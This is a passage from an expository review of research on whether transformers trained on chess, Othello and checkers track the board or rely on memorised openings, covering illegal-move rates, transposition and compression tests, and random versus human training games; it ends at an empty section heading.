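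FEN contains the whole board state but almost nothing about the moves that led to it. A model that reads it can recall a known position but not a known line. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on positions from 10 million Lichess games. They found that 14.7% of the positions in 1,000 games from the following month were also in the training set, mostly from very early in the game.

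### Language models on three kinds of board

Pleiss and colleagues gave general-purpose language models 1,500 positions in FEN and asked for the best move in each. Five hundred were the familiar positions described earlier. Another 500 came from playing 20 random plies and were absent from the master database. For the last 500, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

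They measured the quality of a move by how much it worsened Stockfish's evaluation of the position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), up to a limit of 1,000. Their main results count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000, which mixes illegal moves with poor legal ones. The table separates the two by giving the loss for legal moves only.

| Model | Illegal moves: familiar / 20 random plies / random placement | Average loss of legal moves: familiar / 20 random plies / random placement |
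|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% / 82.4% / 95.8% | 54 / 394 / 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% / 28.0% / 67.6% | 36 / 325 / 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% / 21.0% / 65.0% | 26 / 292 / 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% / 0% / 12.4% | 9 / 70 / 186 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% / 8.2% / 51.6% | 12 / 136 / 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% / 17.0% / 72.0% | 13 / 318 / 392 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 0% / 0% / 0% | 4 / 18 / 54 |

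The losses for Gemini and Claude, and the middle loss for Leela Chess Zero, are calculated from published averages. The GPT figures use the moves those models gave in UCI notation, and the Gemini and Claude figures use the moves they gave in standard chess notation. Pleiss and colleagues collected all the answers between September 2025 and March 2026.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its search considers only legal moves, which explains the zeros in its row. Its average loss also rose, from 4 to 54, so some of the increase in the other rows must come from the positions themselves. When pieces are scattered at random, many are under attack at once, and a single wrong move can lose a queen.

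Pleiss and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing each model with a program that picks legal moves at random. In familiar positions, the legal moves of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as random moves did. In the random placements, no GPT model did better than random play unless it used more reasoning. More damaging mistakes therefore do not fully explain the decline, although strong moves may also be harder to find on such boards.

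### Checks and misread boards

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence than the weak moves. Finding a good move may be harder in a strange position, but the rules are the same in every position, and checking a move against them takes a limited number of steps. They expect a person who knows the rules to slow down on a strange board but still follow them, though they did not test people on these positions.

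However, the side to move is in check in 54.0% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check must get out of check, so most moves that would normally be legal are not. In one such position, with White's king under attack, GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight, and both moves left the king in check. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random placements came from positions where the side to move was in check.

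Every model's illegal-move rate rose even in positions without a check, so checks don't explain the whole increase. In these positions, GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% after 20 random plies to 51.7% in the random placements. The rate for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning rose only from 0% to 0.9%.

The models may also misread the text. To tell what is on c6, a model must find the right row and count across it, adding up the digits for empty squares. Language models split text into tokens based on which strings are common, so the FEN of a popular opening may split into familiar tokens and the FEN of a random board into fragments. A model might recognise the FEN of the Spanish opening as a whole and recall the usual reply without working out where any piece is. Pleiss and colleagues accept that tokenisation may play a part, and they did not try other ways of presenting the board.

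The results with more reasoning fit this explanation. At the moderate setting, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and about 17,000 per random placement, and its illegal-move rate in the random placements fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. With that much text, a model can go through the board square by square. Pleiss and colleagues instead suggest that reasoning mainly helps the model retrieve what it has already learned, because it reduced the loss by a smaller proportion in the random placements than in the familiar positions. Their interpretation relies heavily on this proportional difference, although the absolute improvement was by far the largest in the random placements.

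Claude's figure of 72.0% needs a different correction. In 200 of the 500 random placements, its answer reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens, usually because it began to reason at length instead of giving a move. The rate is 54.3% when these cut-off answers are excluded.

General-purpose language models are an imperfect control because they have to decode the board they are given and their training data isn't public.

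### Transformers trained on boards

Specialised networks avoid most of these problems. Ruoss and colleagues write out each empty square separately, so every square always has the same place in the input. Their largest model has 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. But it chooses only among legal moves, so it can't be used to test whether a model has learned which moves are legal.

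Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size that has to find legal moves by itself. It predicts Stockfish's top move from a given position. They removed from about 528 million training positions every board where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these boards and stranger ones. The last row of the table comes from artificial positions in which White has a king, 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king.

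| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

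The model's rate of legal moves fell much less than its rate of agreement with Stockfish. In the unusual puzzles, it made only four illegal moves in 1,000, and each time it moved a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. The abstracts of two 2026 versions of the work, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* and *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describe the model's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited.

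The last column makes the contrast look larger than it is. A puzzle has one clearly best move, whereas a player with three queens usually has many ways to win, and Stockfish's first choice may be hardly better than its tenth. The fairest comparison is between the two rows of puzzles, where agreement fell by less than three points, although an extra queen doesn't make a board very strange.

Some of the strangest boards are also easy tests of legality. When Black has only a king, White can't be in check or have a pinned piece, which rules out the language models' main errors. The 90.2% in the last row therefore can't be compared with the language models' results on random placements.

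Whole games give better evidence about strategy. Mészáros and colleagues had their model play 500 games of standard chess against five weakened levels of Stockfish, numbered 0 to 4, and it ranked between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in shuffled order, it ranked between levels 0 and 1. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it ranked last. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde.

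On Lichess, where a rating depends mostly on how well opponents cope, the model's Chess960 rating (1571) was close to its standard rating (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, and so lose as much strength in Chess960 as the model does. Stockfish, by contrast, searches for the best move in the same way in both games.

A model that is given the board can still choose illegal moves. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained networks of 25 million parameters on pairs of a position and its best move. One network, trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish, gave a legal move in only 28.3% of positions from checkmate puzzles. Another, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions that excluded the test positions, reached 98.5%. Tang attributes the difference mainly to the kind of position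 in the training data. But the second network also had 244 times as many positions, and the first saw each of its positions thousands of times, which encourages memorisation.

### Does Chess960 expose memorised openings?

Chess960 seems like a good test for memorised openings because its shuffled starting positions make standard opening theory useless. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used it in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) to examine the 270-million-parameter model from Ruoss and colleagues. They trained probes to detect six strategic concepts in the model's activations, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a knight on an advanced square where enemy pawns can't easily drive it away). The standard chess positions came from a published test suite, and strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

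Probes trained on standard positions did worse on Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as 10–20% and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. Their results show a smaller drop, averaging 7.6 percentage points across six concepts and three kinds of probe. The drops ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 points, and only four of the 18 were ten points or more.

Memorised openings probably didn't cause even this smaller drop. The model could have memorised only positions, and those that recur exactly come mostly from the first few moves. Ruoss and colleagues found 1.33% of their puzzle positions in the training data. If the test suite's positions are about as rare in the training data, exact recall contributed little to the scores on standard chess, so losing it can't have lowered them much.

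Unfamiliar arrangements of pieces are a more plausible explanation. Shuffling the back row changes where the pieces tend to stand for much of the game. A probe may have learned that a knight outpost usually occurs with a castled king and certain pawns. In that case, the probe would depend on familiar patterns even if the model did not.

The most accurate kind of probe averaged 82.1% on standard chess and 73.9% when applied to Chess960 without retraining. When Lomasov and colleagues trained it on Chess960 positions, it averaged only 72.0% on Chess960. Retraining should have closed the gap with standard chess if the only problem was that the probe had been fitted to standard positions. The model may represent the concepts less clearly in Chess960, or 240 examples may be too few to train a good probe. Repeating the test with 240 standard positions would show how much the sample size matters.

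Another way to test for memorisation is to keep the position and change a rule. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, by Co and Konuganti, uses a variant with the normal board and pieces in which a capture also blows up the pieces around it. It selects positions where the habits of standard chess conflict with the new rule. On positions chosen in this way, *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave up 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under atomic rules as under standard ones. The board was identical in both cases, so neither an unfamiliar position nor misread text explains the difference well. In some cases, the model correctly worked out in its written reasoning that a move failed under the atomic rule, then played it anyway.

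### Bad moves and illegal moves as evidence

When a model that reads only moves plays poorly outside the usual lines, that doesn't by itself show that it has lost track of the board. Chess-GPT's score fell sharply after random openings, but Mészáros and colleagues' model also played worse in unfamiliar games, even though it was given the board at every turn. That model wasn't imitating weak players either, because it had trained on Stockfish's choices.

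Illegal moves are better evidence that a model has lost track of the board, because a specialised network that is given the board makes few of them even in unfamiliar games. But it does make some, such as moving pinned pieces, and a model that reads only moves will presumably misapply the same rules. Only the illegal moves it makes in excess of the specialised network's suggest a tracking problem.

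To measure how many illegal moves come from having to reconstruct the position, one could train two networks of the same size on the same human games, giving one the moves and the other the board. Both would then be tested on the same positions after random openings. If the network given the moves played illegally in 2% of positions and the other in 0.5%, reconstruction would account for about three-quarters of the first network's illegal moves.

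## Does the model treat two move orders to the same position alike?

A network that takes the move sequence as input can respond differently to two move orders that reach the same position, but one that takes only the board can't, because its input is the same both times.

The prefixes d2d4 g8f6 c2c4 e7e6 and c2c4 e7e6 d2d4 g8f6 are a transposition. Both reach a position where White has pawns on c4 and d4, Black has a knight on f6 and a pawn on e6, and White is to move with the same 30 legal moves. But the prefixes begin and end with different moves, and the first is almost certainly more common because more players open with d2d4 than with c2c4.

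A model that tracks the board state should treat the same 30 moves as legal after both orders. A lookup table has a separate entry for each order, but since both orders are well known, both entries would contain only legal replies, and the table would also pass on this pair. A sharper test also needs orders that are rare or absent in the training games. If White continues with b1c3 and Black with f8b4, the game reaches the Nimzo-Indian Defence. The same six plies can produce that position in nine orders, some of which people play far more often than others.

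Statistics about recent moves can fail even on the common pair. The second order ends with d2d4 g8f6, which is very often followed by c2c4, but here that move is illegal because the pawn has already left c2. The first order ends with c2c4 e7e6, after which the common reply b1c3 is legal. A model that relied on the last two plies could therefore predict a legal move after the first order and an illegal one after the second.

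A model that records which moves have occurred, regardless of order, has the same record for both prefixes and treats them alike without working out the board. In chess, a tester can avoid this by choosing routes that use different moves. For example, b1c3 e7e6 c3b5 g8f6 and b1a3 e7e6 a3b5 g8f6 reach the same position, with White's knight on b5. Othello has no such pairs because discs never leave the board, so two games that reach the same board must have used the same squares. An Othello test therefore also needs games that fill the same squares in different orders and reach different boards.

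### Same pieces, different rules

Two prefixes can lead to the same arrangement of pieces but different legal moves. After e2e4 a7a6 e4e5 d7d5, White can capture en passant with e5d6. If Black makes the same two moves in the other order, e2e4 d7d5 e4e5 a7a6, the capture is illegal because d7d5 was not Black's last move. A model that ignored move order would make the same predictions after both prefixes.

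Castling rights can take longer to matter. Compare these two prefixes:

- g1f3 g8f6 h1g1 f6g8 g1h1 g8f6
- g1f3 g8f6 f3g1 f6g8 g1f3 g8f6

The pieces end up on the same squares, but in the first game White has moved the rook and lost the right to castle kingside. White's legal moves are the same on the next ply because the bishop on f1 still blocks castling. After e2e4 e7e5 f1e2 b8c6, castling with e1g1 is legal only in the second game. A test that compared only the next move would miss the difference.

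The second game has also reached its final position twice. After a third occurrence a player can claim a draw, and a fifth ends the game. Repetition therefore affects when a game can end, but not which moves are legal while it continues. Walker and Lyons leave repetition history out of their state labels but include a count of plies since the last capture or pawn move. This count differs even in the first pair, where it is 0 after e7e6 and 1 after g8f6, so a strict comparison of their full labels would treat those two prefixes as different states.

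### A test from automata theory

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the comparison of prefixes into general measures. They treat a game as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for how each token changes the state. For Othello, the states are the possible boards.

The measures build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s. In the smallest automaton that describes a game, any two different states have at least one sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. In the castling example, the shortest such sequence is five plies long. Prefixes that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations.

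To apply this to a network, one has to decide which continuations it "accepts", since a network gives every token at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues use a threshold ε, normally 0.01. After a prefix x, the model accepts a continuation a₁ … aₖ if

p(aᵢ | x a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) > ε for every i from 1 to k.

The compression measure takes two prefixes that lead to the same state. The model scores 1 if every continuation it accepts after the first prefix is one it also accepts after the second, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over many states.

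The distinction measures compare how the model treats two prefixes that lead to different states. Under the rules, some continuations are legal only after the first prefix. Distinction recall is the share of the shortest such continuations that the model accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is calculated from the shortest continuations that the model accepts only after the first prefix. It is the share of these that are legal only after that prefix.

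A model needs to do well on both compression and distinction. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. With 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of one-seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states without tracking the board. It would score perfectly on compression because it treats all prefixes alike, but its distinction recall is 0.

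### Two Othello models

Vafa and colleagues tested the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on random games.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

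Transpositions were found by simulating 1,000 random games and picking boards that at least two of the games had reached. For each pair of move orders leading to the same board, the model generated 30 continuations after one and was tested on whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the model rejected even one move.

We can learn little from the championship model's score of 0.00 about how it handles two popular move orders, because the test openings came from random play. Hardly any two of 1,000 random games still share a board after about eight plies, so the test boards must have come from very early in the game. Even so, many of the openings were probably unfamiliar to a model trained on championship games. If the compilers of those games had rotated them all to start with the same move, about three-quarters of the test prefixes would begin with a move that never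 came first in training.

Another of their experiments counts only illegal moves. As the model generated a game, they sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one, which they call a detour. Without detours, both models always produced legal games. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, the championship model produced a fully legal game 66% of the time, and at 10%, only 5% of the time. The random-game model stayed at 97% or higher, even when half the moves were detours. Replacing moves with the model's least likely legal choice gave similar results.

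The 66% overstates how well the model handled disturbed games, because a 1% chance per ply leaves about 55% of 60-ply games untouched. If all the untouched games were legal, only about a quarter of the disturbed ones were. The championship model evidently had trouble following the rules away from its usual games. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model, trained on over a hundred times as many games, survived far better against an opponent that used the same kind of detour in chess.

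### Move order carries information about the player

A model trained on human games can fail the compression test without having lost track of the board. Even a perfect predictor of human play could fail, because move order helps it guess who is playing. Advanced players open with c2c4 more often than beginners do. Some players also choose a move order to avoid a variation they dislike, and will make different choices later for the same reason.

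The earlier formula for playing strength also applies to players' habits. The perfect prediction averages what each kind of player would do in the position, weighted by how likely that kind of player is given the prefix. Two orders that reach the same position can give different weights. Suppose that 2% of beginners and 0.2% of strong players would play h2h4 in the first example's position. If 80% of the people who reach it by one order are beginners, the correct probability for h2h4 is 1.64%. If only 30% of those who reach it by the other order are beginners, the correct probability is 0.74%. With a threshold of 1%, the perfect predictor accepts h2h4 after the first order and rejects it after the second. It therefore fails the test, although both of its probabilities are correct and the move is legal both times.

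There is good evidence that past moves help predict human play even when a network also receives the board. *Otter* (2026) reports that adding the last 20 moves to a chess model raised its accuracy at predicting the player's move by 5.24 percentage points over a version that used only the position. In *Chessformer*, the benefit of including earlier positions shrank steadily as players' ratings rose. Some of this benefit may come from the players' current plans rather than their general habits, and neither result isolates the effect of reaching the same position by different move orders. But a model that gave identical probabilities after every order would probably predict human moves less accurately.

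The objection doesn't apply to random games, where earlier moves contain no information about anyone's preferences. The threshold also works much better for a model trained on random games. In a position with ten legal moves, each should get a probability of about 10%, well above the threshold, and illegal moves should get almost nothing. A model trained on human games gives many legal moves a probability near or below 1%. Thirty continuations of 50 plies contain 1,500 moves, so if moves just above the threshold have a combined probability of 1% at each ply, about 15 of them will appear in the sample. A slight change in any one of their probabilities can make the pair fail.

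Distinction recall has a similar problem. The continuations that test it come from random legal play, and a model trained on championship games may reject many of them because good players rarely make such moves. A recall of 0.27 therefore doesn't mean the model failed to distinguish 73% of the boards.

The published tests of different thresholds come from another domain, turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan, on which Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers. The state there is the current intersection and the destination. For the model trained on random routes, lowering the threshold ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 raised compression precision from 0.46 to 0.99 but cut distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. They note that no threshold made any of the street models look coherent on all the measures. Balogh and Jelasity nevertheless consider the threshold ad hoc, which is one reason they tested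 only whether a model's chosen move is legal.

A later study of street maps suggests another explanation for failures of compression. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines 146 pairs of routes in which both routes lead to the same intersection, and 94 of the pairs fail the compression test. In all 146, the correct intersection could be decoded from the model after both routes. Longer continuations led to more illegal turns and lower compression scores. The model had evidently represented the shared intersection correctly and went wrong later, as the continuations moved away from its training data. If the championship Othello model behaves the same way, its score of 0.00 could reflect poor tracking later in the game rather than a failure to recognise the transposition.

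### Comparing legal moves instead of probabilities

A fairer test would compare which moves the model treats as legal after each order and ignore how likely it thinks a person is to play them. One simple measure is the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves:

I(x) = Σ p(m | x), summed over every move m that is illegal after the prefix x.

A perfect predictor of human play would have an I(x) of zero after every order, because no player can make those moves. If a model's I(x) is low after common orders and much higher after rare ones that reach the same position, the difference can't come from accurately predicting players' habits. The likely causes are approximate recall, move statistics, or a method of tracking the board that works less well on unfamiliar sequences.

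This measure doesn't show whether the model recognises legal moves that people seldom play. To test that, a tester could give the model the starting square of the move, as Toshniwal and colleagues did. After either order in the first example, the model should predict a3, c3 or d2 when given b1, and c2, b3, a4, d2 or d3 when given d1. The tester could take the model's three highest-ranked squares for b1 and its five highest for d1, then check whether each set is the same after both orders.

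Even this comparison would be noisy. Training on human games does little to make a model rank an unpopular legal move above an illegal one, so two orders could produce different sets of moves for that reason alone. Comparing pairs of common orders with pairs that include a rare order would show how much of the difference comes from unfamiliar orders.

Nobody appears to have published a direct transposition test on a chess model trained on human games. The closest experiment is in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, where GPT-4o had to convert Lichess game records into FEN. The score depends on how well the legal continuations from GPT-4o's board match those from the correct board. GPT-4o did worse on longer sequences, although its probability of giving a legal next move remained close to one. The experiment only compares the model's board with the correct one, so it can't show whether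 two move orders that reach the same position produce the same errors.

Walker and Lyons have published suitable chess test games and the code that builds their training set from public Lichess games. A tester could search the test games for positions that the training games reach only through different sequences of moves. Recalling exact sequences can't help in these positions, so a next-move model that relied on such recall should make illegal moves more often there than after prefixes of training games of the same length.

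### Different boards with the same legal moves

A model can treat two move orders to the same position alike when predicting moves and still handle them differently in another task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move sequences leading to the same board had the same label. They then trained a pretrained network further on 100 labelled examples and looked at the labels it predicted for other sequences, repeating this with 100 sets of labels.

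If the network generalises according to the board, two move orders that reach the same board should always get the same label, and move sequences that lead to different boards should get the same label only by chance. Vafa and colleagues measured both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

In an ordinary sample of Othello games, two prefixes nearly always lead to the same board if they contain the same moves, and to different boards otherwise. A network that recorded which moves were played, but not their order, would therefore appear to recognise boards. To prevent this, the test used 210 openings of ten plies, all containing the same ten moves in different orders.

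| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without earlier training on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The transformer was trained on 20 million games, and its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Yet learning to predict moves did not make it more consistent across move orders that reach the same board, and it made the model worse at telling different boards apart. The four other network designs tested, all recurrent, also became worse at telling boards apart after training on Othello moves.

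Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. The trained transformer's score for separating two different boards was 0.625 when the boards allowed different moves and 0.458 when they allowed the same moves. They conclude that the networks often recover just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal next.

This doesn't show that the rest of the board is missing from the model. Jylin04 and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's later layers contain many neurons that detect legal moves, so a network trained further on only 100 examples may rely on those features and make little use of the board in earlier layers. The transformer trained on Othello moves also did much better than the one without that training on other tasks that depend on the discs. For example, it learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared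 with 75.4%. It had evidently learned something useful about the colours, even though its generalisation from the random labels didn't follow the exact board.

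## Does training on random games remove the shortcut?

Games of random legal moves contain no favourite variations or playing habits, so a network trained on them has much less to gain from recalling openings or predicting the moves people tend to play. This seems to matter a great deal in Othello. Li and colleagues found that their model trained on championship games made an illegal top prediction 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for their model trained on random games.

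The two models also had very different amounts of training data. Li and colleagues collected 140,526 championship games from two websites and trained on 80% of them, or about 112,000. The random-game model had 20 million games, almost 180 times as many. Each model was tested on unseen games of its own kind, so the two error rates come from different tests.

### What differs between the two kinds of game

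The number of games is the easiest difference to remove. This would mean training two copies of the same network for equally long, one on human games and the other on the same number of random games, and testing both on the same positions.

Human games also repeat their openings, so a large collection has less variety in its early plies than its size suggests. One could measure the effect by keeping only one game for each twelve-ply opening in a human collection, then comparing the result with an ordinary sample of the same size. The reverse experiment would add repetition to random games by starting each one from one of a few hundred fixed openings. Later moves would still be random, so only the repetition would change.

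Finally, people choose good moves, so some legal moves never appear in human games, just as illegal moves never do. In random games, every legal move is equally likely. One can isolate this effect by keeping the human games but training the network to predict all the legal moves after each prefix instead of the one played.

### Equal numbers of Othello games

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* trained seven kinds of network on samples of different sizes from both original Othello collections. The table shows the share of GPT-2's top predictions that were illegal moves when the model had not been pretrained on ordinary language.

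| Training games | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 113,000 (all) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| About 24 million (all) | – | Under 0.1% |

With 20,000 games of each type, all seven networks made fewer errors when trained on championship games than on random games. Even with 2 million random games, their error rates were 7.7% to 16.3%, compared with 3.6% to 5.7% for the full championship collection. Random games led to fewer errors only when there were about 200 times as many, so the number of games is enough to explain the original gap. The larger collections may also have given the networks more training steps, which would account for part of the improvement.

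This comparison probably makes the human-game models look better than they are. Each network was again tested on unseen games of the kind it was trained on, and human games resemble one another more than random ones do. A human-game model can also put most of its probability on one move, which makes an illegal move less likely to rank first. The random-game model has to spread its probability over all the legal moves, so it needs a more accurate representation of the board to reach the same legal-move rate.

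In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a transformer's attention shows how moves depend on each other. They tested the original model trained on human championship games on 1,000 random Othello games. On average, 95% of its predictions were legal, almost the same as its 94.83% on championship games. The rate was lower between plies 10 and 30, however, and after 15 random plies only 88% of its next moves were legal.

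Rohekar and colleagues suggest that the model may do better at the very start of a game because it has memorised surface statistics of the opening. A simpler possibility is that a board with few discs is easier to work out. With an error rate of 5% per move, only about one 60-ply game in 20 would be free of errors if errors were independent. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that the championship model rarely completed a legal game when random moves replaced a tenth of its own.

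On random test games, about 5% of predictions were illegal for the championship model, which was trained on 112,000 human games. The rate was 13.6% to 21.2% for the networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that were trained on 200,000 random games. Models may therefore learn the rules of Othello at least as well from human games as from the same number of random games, even for use in random positions. This needs a direct test, because the networks and training settings differed between the two studies. But the studies got similar error rates from the championship games (5.17% and 5.6% for GPT-2), so the settings are less likely to explain the whole difference.

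### Why the chess results seem to point the other way

In chess, the model trained on human games appears much more robust than the one trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity had an opponent play random legal moves after an opening from each model's own training data. This led the model trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in 67.3% of games, compared with 10.7% for the model trained on 16 million Lichess games. On unseen games of the type each was trained on, the two models had almost identical legal-move rates, 99.86% and 99.85%.

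The table separates illegal moves from false endings, which also count as successes for the opponent. The last column estimates how often a model played illegally, assuming it made half of the plies after the opening.

| Training games | Opponent succeeded | Illegal move | False ending | Average plies after opening | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79 | 15 |
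| 500,000 human (Millionbase) | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65 | 22 |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 29.8% | 35.6% | 93 | 6.4 |
| 8 million engine games | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 52 | 4.7 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 107 | 1.7 |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50 | 1.9 |

For the two largest collections, the sixfold gap shrinks to twofold when only illegal moves count, and it disappears when game length is also considered. The random-game model had to make about 53 moves per game and the Lichess model about 25, and both made an illegal move roughly once every 500 to 600 moves.

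The Lichess model's games are probably shorter because it has learned to play good moves and soon checkmates an opponent that moves at random. A model trained on random games has not learned to favour checkmate over other legal moves, so its games last longer and it has more chances to fail.

Illegal moves and false endings account for failures in 25.7% of the random-game model's games, but another 41.6% fail for unexplained reasons. Most of these games probably ran past 150 plies, the limit in the training data. Consistent with this, the unexplained share is largest for the models whose games last longest. If the unexplained failures were illegal moves instead, the random-game model's illegal-move rate would be about 10 per 1,000 moves, and the Lichess model would be clearly better. The published breakdown doesn't show which explanation is correct.

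The models also started from different positions, because a familiar opening is an ordinary human one for the Lichess model but ten plies of random play for the random-game model. The Lichess model's own moves then tend to produce normal positions, whereas the random-game model adds arbitrary moves to those of its opponent.

The ranking of the two models changes with the opponent. When each model also chose White's moves, the failure rate was 17.2% for the random-game model and 28.7% for the Lichess model. Most of the Lichess model's failures were false endings, and it made illegal moves in only 3.0% of games, compared with 6.0% for the random-game model. A single failure rate therefore can't show which kind of training game gives a model better knowledge of the rules.

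The two models trained on 500,000 games each are the most closely matched in training-set size. Their legal-move rates on their own test games were again almost equal, at 96.3% for random games and 96.4% for human ones. Against the random opponent, the human-game model made more illegal moves (22 per 1,000, compared with 15), as expected if some of its success on human games depended on human habits. But the random collection contains 29% more plies, and a random opponent produces games more like those in it, so the advantage for random training is modest at best.

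The number of games had a much larger effect. Going from 500,000 random games to 10 million cut the estimated rate of illegal moves from 15 per 1,000 to 1.7 per 1,000. All the models went through their training data three times, so those with more games also trained for longer.

### Learning every legal move

Balogh and Jelasity also tried changing the training target as described above. After each prefix, the network had to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece and then, given the starting square, to each of that piece's legal destinations. The games stayed the same, but a strong, rarely played move now counted the same as a terrible one.

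Listing every legal move during training cut the share of illegal moves on unseen Lichess games from 0.15% to 0.02% for the model trained on human games. It made no real difference for the model trained on 10 million random games (0.14% and 0.15%). This is good evidence that learning only the moves people choose makes the rules harder to learn. The moves played in random games are already a fair sample of the legal ones, so listing them all adds little once there are enough games.

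The new target didn't reliably help with smaller collections. The share of illegal moves fell slightly, from 3.6% to 3.3%, for the 500,000 human games, but rose from 3.7% to 4.6% for the 500,000 random ones.

Against the random opponent, the Lichess model trained in this way failed in 91.4% of games, compared with 10.7% before. The training no longer favoured good play, so games lasted 132 plies after the opening instead of 50, and many came close to or passed the 150-ply limit. Illegal moves accounted for 15.1% of games and false endings for 1.6%. But the estimated rate of illegal moves rose only slightly, from 1.9 to 2.3 per 1,000.

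Networks trained on the same Lichess games thus had a very low failure rate if they learned which moves people prefer, and a very high one if they didn't. Much of the ordinary Lichess model's apparent reliability must come from playing well enough to keep its games short and normal. Balogh and Jelasity think the new target teaches the rules more explicitly, and point out that games against the models trained with it usually last longer. But it requires a chess program to list the legal moves during training, so the network no longer learns from game records alone.

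### Checkers: a failure that is hard to interpret

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) found an even larger advantage for human games in checkers. The researchers trained transformers on either 22,607 human games or 16 million random ones. The models read and wrote game records one character at a time. The researchers then had each model generate 100 games and counted the moves before the first error.

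After 600,000 training steps on human games, the four-layer and eight-layer models each produced 100 legal games out of 100. The two-layer model produced 93 and the one-layer model none. The eight-layer model's games contained 4,808 legal moves. The model trained on random games produced only about 100 legal moves, although it was trained on about 700 times as many games.

The human-game result could be largely recall. Each training step used a batch of 100 sequences. If each sequence was one game, the model was trained on each human game about 2,700 times, compared with about four times for each random game. After so much repetition, a network with 25 million parameters may have reproduced memorised games, which would all be legal. Joshi and colleagues don't report checking whether the generated games also occurred in the training data.

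The random-game result is suspicious for a different reason. The model manages only about one legal move per game, while even a lookup table could continue most games legally for several plies. Checkers begins with only seven legal moves, so the first few plies of almost any game would occur hundreds of times among 16 million random ones. The model has therefore failed at something simpler than tracking the board.

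Probes could read the board about equally well from both trained models. In the best layer of each eight-layer model, they identified the state of a square correctly 87.2% of the time after training on random games and 86.6% after training on human games, compared with 75.7% for an untrained network. The random-game model's difficulty in producing legal games may therefore have been in writing moves in the correct format. A game was counted as over after one wrong character. Joshi and colleagues describe training on random games as less stable, and list their failure to get legal games from the random-game model as a limitation of the study.

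### The missing test of repeated openings

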